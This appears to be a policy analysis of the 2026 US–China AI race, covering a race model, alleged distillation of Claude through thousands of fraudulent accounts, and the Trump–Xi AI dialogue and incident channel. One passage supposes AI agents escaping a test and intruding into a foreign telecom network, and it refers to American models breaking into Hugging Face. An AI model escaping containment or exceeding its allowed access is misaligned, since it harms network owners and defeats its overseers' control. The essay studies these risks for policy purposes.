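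Gan's estimate of how much a slowdown would delay a lab is more useful here. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a lab that slows its research reaches each later stage with more chips. Cutting research from 50% to 25% of compute delays the finish only from 18 months to 22.1. A rival on the same path but six months behind would finish at 24 months. By Gan's formula, the leader could cut research to about 19% of its compute before the rival caught up. If these numbers are roughly right, rules could slow American labs considerably without erasing a six-month lead, as long as the rival could not copy the leader's work along the way.

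The type of rule matters too. If every lab had to put 25% of its compute into safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. Gan makes a similar objection to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab would still gain as much from going faster.

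A laboratory game suggests that the follower in an AI race may be a bigger worry than the leader. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Players who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe move. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a large enough lead lets the leader win safely. If governments behave more like the players, a large American lead could make Chinese developers more reckless, though players in a game are a poor stand-in for governments.

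### How much a few months matter

Representative Brian Mast's example of a six-day lead concerned holes in software, where a short lead could be decisive. But the lead helps only if defenders get the model first and software owners install the fixes, which often takes more than six days. His argument supports giving defenders early access at least as well as it supports leaving AI companies alone.

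Others worry that the first country to reach some threshold would win for good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as a key question whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. Gan's equations show that even a constant lag might matter more as the race goes on, because AI speeds up AI research and each six months covers more ground than the last. Six months into the race, the leader has covered about 10% of the distance and a rival six months behind is just starting. When the leader finishes, the rival has covered only about 29%.

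Even so, the rival would finish six months later unless the leader used the interval to stop it. That would take sabotage, force or an economic advantage the rival could not overcome, and having the better model does not guarantee any of these. A rival that expected such a move would also have a reason to strike first. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals in which the threat of sabotaging data centers keeps both countries cooperating.

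Belief in a permanent win can be dangerous whether or not it is true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A race would also leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of frontier models so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

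Critics answer that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies, and that if one developer slows down, another will press ahead. Gan's results partly support the second objection. When one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. This weakens the case for voluntary restraint by one company or country, but not the case for rules that bind everyone.

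A lead of a few months matters least if the benefits of AI come from wide use, a view that fits China's emphasis on putting AI into its industries. A factory that needs two years to reorganize around AI loses little by starting with a model six months older. A short lead matters more for cyberattacks and AI research, where people can use a better model as soon as they have it. It would do little to secure most of the benefits Trump cited on August 19, such as construction jobs.

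### How a lead leaks

If copying cut a lead of 0.4 to 0.2 in the two-team example, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and the chance of disaster would triple to 60%. Gan concludes that complete openness would have the opposite effect, because if every lab published its findings at once, nobody could get ahead and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. The two results are compatible because partial, one-way copying narrows the gap but still leaves a prize for coming first.

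AI advances pass between the US and China most visibly through published research and open weights, and they go in both directions. DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to train smaller models based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, then released them. American companies also build on Chinese weights, as Cursor's maker did with a Moonshot model. Since the strongest American models are closed, the US currently loses little of its lead this way.

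Employees who change jobs also take know-how with them, which is very hard to measure and usually legal unless it includes trade secrets. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Distillation is harder to prevent because the copier needs only answers from a model already on sale. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, often through false accounts.

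### The accusation against Moonshot

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Fortune (2026) reported the complaint alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models.

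Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar charge against Chinese companies in general in April. On July 22, about a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build the model, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", in breach of export controls. Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

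Researchers quickly objected that the distillation claim lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). China said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

Moonshot employee Randy Xia gave the most specific reply, reported in 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia wrote that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. The argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had first released Fable 5 about five weeks before K3, and July 1 was probably the date of its return after a temporary withdrawal. Moonshot could also have trained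 most of K3 earlier and used Fable's answers only in the last stage. Five weeks would be tight for that, but not absurd. Still, Xia's timeline makes it unlikely that Fable accounts for most of what K3 can do.

The Decoder suggested that K3's weak cybersecurity scores are consistent with copying from a model that refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic's own research weakens this inference, because it found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous cyber skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about the subject. Moonshot may also have trained K3 less on hacking.

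### The September evidence

On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made more detailed accusations in a joint advisory. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had been extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

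Two days later Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, over nine times the total for all three labs in February. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. But Qwen3.7-Max came out on May 19, so most of those exchanges probably came too late to explain its performance, though earlier copying might explain it.

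Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot differed from Kratsios's. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that the great majority of the requests went to Claude's Opus models. This is much stronger evidence that Moonshot learned from Claude than it is for the claim about Fable.

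If Anthropic is right, some people who thought they were judging Kimi were actually judging Claude. Testers can rule this out by running a model's published weights on their own machines, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to them. But its report is far more specific than Kratsios's post, and Beijing seems to have taken part of it seriously. China's internet regulator began investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Claude, according to people who spoke to The Information. In one case in Anthropic's report, requests from an engineer at a large state-owned company contained internal code and working passwords.

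China's foreign ministry publicly called the US advisory's claims unfounded accusations and smears, Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry said that distillation was common practice, that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also offered to discuss the issue with the United States. Distillation itself is normal, as the ministry said, but that does not answer the complaint about fake accounts and stolen payment details.

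### How much copying explains

Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation has narrowed the American lead. Anthropic says its own distillation experiments produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected. How much distillation helped Qwen or Kimi also depends on what their developers could already do.

Distillation helps a follower stay close more than it helps it take the lead. The copier has to wait for a model's release, collect its answers, train on them and test the result, and by then the original developer may have something newer. A lag that stays at several months for years could therefore come from heavy copying, but it could also come from steady independent progress by developers with less compute.

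Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting distillation. But a model keeps what it has already learned, so better detection would hinder only future copying. Bans have also been hard to enforce. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

Just Security argues that companies' technical defenses will not deter Chinese labs and that the government has to act. Keeping a model off the public market seems to help, since Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, but it means giving up most customers. Requiring all American developers to check who is buying access would cost less, and it would be a regulation that protects the lead, though it would not stop labs that use credentials stolen from real companies.

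## What Trump and Xi discussed and agreed on AI

Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in Beijing in May, so Trump's August forecast that it would probably come up with Xi was a safe one. They discussed it again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Both governments have confirmed two results in writing: a dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. American officials also reported that Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", to keep humans involved in military decisions and to support "minimum guardrails". The Chinese texts support the claim about military decisions only loosely, and do not support the other two. Neither government has published anything that limits what American or Chinese companies may build.

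### Beijing in May

During Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether the two countries might agree on guardrails for AI. Trump said he and Xi had talked about it, but that it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other". He soon added that "we want to have some guardrails". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article that reprints the interview, also includes Trump's account of telling Xi about the American lead. Trump said Xi was "very surprised at how well we have done with AI", but no Chinese account appears to mention any surprise.

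On the flight home, reporters asked Trump which guardrails he had in mind. "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," he replied, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The two countries had no standard set of guardrails, so it was unclear which ones he meant. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminal groups.

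The White House's May 17 summary of the trip, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft and farm trade, including beef and poultry, but does not mention AI. Beijing made the first official announcement about AI two days later, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a reporter's question. Guo said the two heads of state had "constructive exchanges" and had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

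Despite the omission, Trump may still have agreed to something, since Bessent had described much the same plan on television. The fact sheet mostly listed sales and market openings, and a promise to talk may have seemed too minor to include. But the White House also had a reason to leave it out, because Trump was about to postpone his executive order on AI to protect the American lead.

The two governments had held formal talks on AI once before, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) called those talks candid and constructive. The talks produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about restrictions on chips. Six months later, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear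 weapons. After Trump returned to office, the two governments mostly argued about chips instead.

Two specialists traced the revival of the AI talks to the limited release of Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote that the release had turned a vague discussion of governance into a practical one about cyberattacks. Chinese officials first treated the model as hype, or as a pretext for keeping China out. Lee thought they had since begun to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, made a similar argument and suggested that Washington consider helping China use such models for defense.

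### The proposal in Manhattan

In July, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit, with Bessent leading the American side. Triolo expected little from a first meeting beyond agreement on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Agreed definitions would have been useful, because a rule or reporting duty for frontier models means little until both sides know which models it covers. Neither government has published such a definition.

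Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters on September 20. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described this as a line of communication rather than a treaty, and told reporters that more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" was very important. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) also cites a Nikkei report that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask developers in both countries to share threat information.

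Greer said controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the discussion, although Beijing had consistently pressed to reopen them. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they included AI. Xinhua's summary listed AI alongside trade and investment but did not mention the alert proposal. The two sides agreed to meet again on AI but did not set a date, place or format.

The officials who negotiate tariffs led the 2026 talks, an unusual choice for a technical subject. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese team, with support from China's technology and internet agencies. The tariff negotiators meet often and their presidents listen to them, which probably explains why a proposal made on Sunday could become an agreement by the end of the week. It is less clear that they are the right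 people to decide what should count as an AI incident.

### Two versions of the Washington agreement

Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. At the talks on September 24, he said that AI should stay under human control, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026), which cited Xinhua. The White House issued its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25. The Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), followed on September 26, with AI as the seventh of its eight items.

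The American wording in this table comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026):

| | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" for "SI" |
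| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | "Super intelligence" instead of AI | No mention |

The sentences match so closely that negotiators almost certainly agreed on the wording together, so the channel and the dialogue are the best-documented results of the year's AI diplomacy. The sentences differ slightly on timing. "By November" would have allowed a meeting in October, and "established" sounds more complete than "agree on the establishment". Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests the two governments counted the September talks as the first.

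The last row shows a real disagreement over terminology. Trump had decided that US documents would use "super intelligence", which he considered "much more accurate" because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House reported that Xi had agreed to the term, but China has not adopted it. The Chinese ministry used "AI" throughout its list, and so did Xinhua when it reported Xi's remarks in November. Xi may have agreed out of politeness, or accepted that the Americans would use their own term.

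The choice of term could affect what the agreement covers. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. Under that definition, an agreement about "SI incidents" might not cover a break-in by today's AI agents, whereas under Trump's it covers any AI system. The Chinese text uses "AI incidents", which makes it much more likely that both sides intended the broader meaning.

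Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, Reuters later recalled. He seems not to have regarded the channel as a guardrail. That is reasonable if a guardrail is a restriction on what companies may do, since a duty to report incidents doesn't limit what they can build.

### What the incident channel would do

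The channel addresses the risk that one country will mistake an AI incident for an attack by the other's government. If AI agents belonging to an American company escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese telecom network, much as American models broke into Hugging Face this year, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers. They couldn't easily tell whether the company had lost control of its software, criminals had stolen it or a US agency was attacking. If their government assumed it was a US attack, it might retaliate. An early message from Washington with the times, the servers involved and the steps taken to stop the agents could prevent that. The same would apply if a Chinese company's agents broke into an American network.

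Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Berkowitz also pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Both questions were still unanswered in early December.

The published texts refer only to "incidents", without the national security threshold in Bessent's September proposal. In November he spoke of "serious" incidents. A cyberattack on a power grid would presumably have to be reported. It is less clear whether a government would have to report a dangerous model that had escaped from a laboratory but had not yet done any harm, or an attack by a third country's hackers using a Chinese open-weight model. China might say it was not responsible for the second case, while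 for the United States such an attack would be close to the main reason for having talks. Each government will also decide for itself whether an incident qualifies, and may be slow to report one that embarrasses a leading company.

Neither text names an office to answer warnings. Bessent and He negotiated the arrangement, but a treasury is poorly suited to handling an urgent overnight warning about malicious software. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, so a serious cyberattack might fall under either arrangement. The AI developer will often know about an incident first, and a government can pass on a warning only after the developer has told it.

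The texts do not require the recipient of an alert to reply, or the sender to shut down a system, hand over records or help with repairs. This may have made the channel easier to agree on, but it also means that a government could send a brief notice, refuse to answer any further questions and still keep its promise.

Satellites can detect a missile launch, but there is no equivalent for checking a report about an AI agent. The victim of an attack can confirm some details, such as which servers it came from and which flaw it used. The victim can't confirm intent without the developer's records, which could reveal how the model works or which networks it had already entered. A government that had attacked on purpose could falsely report an accident.

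A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let p be the chance, before any message arrives, that the intrusion was an accident. Let r be the share of accidents that the other government reports, and f the share of deliberate attacks that it falsely reports as accidents. After an alert, the chance that the intrusion was an accident is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

With invented figures of p = 0.5 and r = 0.8, the results are:

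| Share of attacks disguised as accidents (f) | Chance of an accident after an alert | Chance of an accident after no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |

An alert is very reassuring if lying is rare, but worthless if a guilty government would send one as often as an innocent one. As the last column shows, once a channel works well, silence looks like guilt, so a government that has not yet heard from its own company could come under more suspicion than if the channel had never existed. Prompt reporting by developers to their own governments is therefore almost as important as the channel itself.

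Testing the channel on small incidents would let each side compare the other's reports with its own evidence and learn how far to trust them. If the two sides used it only for serious incidents, the first message might arrive in the middle of a crisis, before either side knew how far to trust the other's reports.

### Shenzhen in November

Bessent gave the fullest account of the American aims on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). More than six weeks after the Washington summit,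 he described the alert channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish and did not claim that it was running.

Sharing test methods would be the most substantial of these plans. American and British testers already know much about Chinese models because they can download them, while Chinese testers have no comparable access to the strongest American models. A common method would at least let each government understand the other's results. But it could also help developers learn which dangerous abilities the other side tests for, which gives both governments a reason to withhold some details.

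Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. In the Chinese summary's only sentence on AI, Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The summary does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. The White House does not appear to have issued a fact sheet like those for the Beijing and Washington meetings. Its release on the trip, *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), promoted an interview with Fox News.

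The American version of what the leaders agreed comes from interviews, and the best-known phrase from them, "minimum guardrails", is the hardest to confirm. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) attributes it to an NBC interview. In this account, Trump said that he and Xi both had a strong interest in super intelligence and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. There seems to be no available NBC transcript or news agency report that contains the phrase.

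BigGo Finance is an aggregator, and its quotations look as though they were translated from English into another language and back. For example, it quotes Trump on China's "limitless demand" for farm goods, while Ng, who covered the summit in Shenzhen, quotes him as saying "insatiable appetite". Trump probably did speak favorably of basic guardrails, as he had in May and earlier in November. But "minimum guardrails" may not be his exact words, and it is certainly not the name of an agreement. Even in BigGo Finance's account, the two men agreed that some guardrails would be good but did not choose any.

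Bessent's claim about military AI is better sourced. The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report. Later in the interview, Bessent described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would leave many smaller decisions to machines.

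"Involved" is vague too, since it covers both an officer who approves each target and one who launches a hundred drones and lets them choose their own. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower but much clearer, because it required human control over one kind of decision. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the new pledge would work. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with what Bessent said, but it isn't specific to the military, and Xi had said nearly the same thing in September. China has published nothing that commits its armed forces to Bessent's version.

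It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November was separate from the leaders' meeting. The Korea Times thought the phrase in the September fact sheet meant the leaders' own meeting, and Bessent said that Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. If the leaders' meeting was the exchange, they had to cover AI in the same hour as trade, Taiwan, Iran and drug enforcement. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session for officials or technical experts that month.

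### Who needed the talks more

American officials said the US could hold the talks because it was winning. In May, Bessent called the US the "undisputed leader" and said China was "substantially behind us", and in a June speech he said China was talking because the US was ahead. At other times he sounded less comfortable. Seth (2026) covered the same June appearance under the headline *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September, less than two weeks before the Manhattan talks, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*.

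Chinese officials avoided the question of who was ahead. Guo spoke of "two leading AI powers" without ranking them, as Bessent had. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the Beijing summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework. Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, emphasized shared risks and the chance to cooperate. Other state media and commentators were blunter. In July, according to Asia Times, they claimed that China's AI partnerships had frightened Washington into seeking talks, which implies that the American position was weakening.

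A shrinking American lead cannot explain the original agreement, which came two months before the partnerships and Kimi K3. In the weeks before the Beijing summit, the news was about American gains with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A shrinking lead could still have made American officials more eager for talks by September, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

Lee's account fits the dates better, and it partly supports Bessent. If Chinese officials feared hacking tools that they did not have, the American lead gave them a reason to talk. But Washington had a reason too. Bessent said in May that he worried about criminals and other groups getting hold of powerful models, and the strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese. A six-month lead doesn't solve that problem, but Chinese developers could reduce it by being more careful about what they release. Both sides would have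 had these reasons whether the gap was three months or twelve.

Either a confident leader or a nervous one could have accepted the terms. Both countries would send alerts and exchange views, and neither made a visible concession on AI. The exclusion of chip controls suited the United States, which may reflect bargaining strength. It may also mean only that the US would not discuss them in this forum, just as China would not discuss many things that Americans wanted. Trump said that Nvidia's H200 chips had come up in Beijing, so the leaders did not avoid the subject altogether. Neither summary of the Washington summit mentions distillation, although China had offered to discuss it.

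The public record contains no Chinese promise to restrict open-weight releases in return for access to American defensive tools, and no arrangement under which China reported more than the United States did. Either would be evidence that the American lead shaped the bargain. There is also no sign in the record that the talks slowed AI development in either country. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed robust regulation, and new American chip restrictions took effect. Bessent said the next day that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

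### Useful working groups or a way to stall

The Associated Press reported that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some analysts valued the smaller steps. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The argument is that goodwill between two presidents can vanish quickly, while officials who already know whom to call can keep a problem from growing. Bessent instead emphasized the leaders, who he said had never before met face to face so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

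Analysts who favor talks disagree about what the talks should aim for. Triolo has proposed a mechanism for the governments to define red lines on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity, military escalation, the theft of models and use by third parties. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase. It recommends regular meetings between technical experts from the main agencies, and warns against treating them as a negotiation over concessions.

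The Brookings approach seems the better start. Experts could compare test results or agree on what an alert should contain without deciding which country leads in AI, and red lines would be hard to enforce before the two sides could check each other's reports. The risk is that expert meetings replace decisions. Both governments spoke well of the 2024 Geneva talks and were interested in continuing them, but two years later officials were starting again with much the same agenda.

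A harsher view is that China gains from the talks themselves. Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan told Reuters that the summits had achieved Xi's goal, "which was to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, said that the United States had strategically "gained nothing", while China had won room on Taiwan and an easing of the technology embargo. The claim about the embargo is doubtful, because Washington had just tightened its chip rules. Rogers Pay of the consultancy Trivium China thought that just keeping the relationship steady was significant after the US midterm elections and the scandal at Nvidia. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports these assessments, which cover the summits as a whole and focus more on trade, Taiwan and rare earths than on AI.

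Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said in that article that the Chinese had learned not to fulfil their side of a promise all at once: "They'll do it step by step." Holding some of it back preserves their leverage if Washington takes a harder line. That makes sense for soybeans, which China can buy in installments. But a partly built incident channel is not much use in an emergency, and each month without a named contact or a trial message lengthens the period in which an accident could look like an attack.

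Trump and Xi expect to meet in mid-December, for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Their trade truce expires on January 10, so extending it will probably take priority. Neither government has announced an AI agenda for the meeting, and Shen doesn't expect very big progress on any issue, only "stability and stability".
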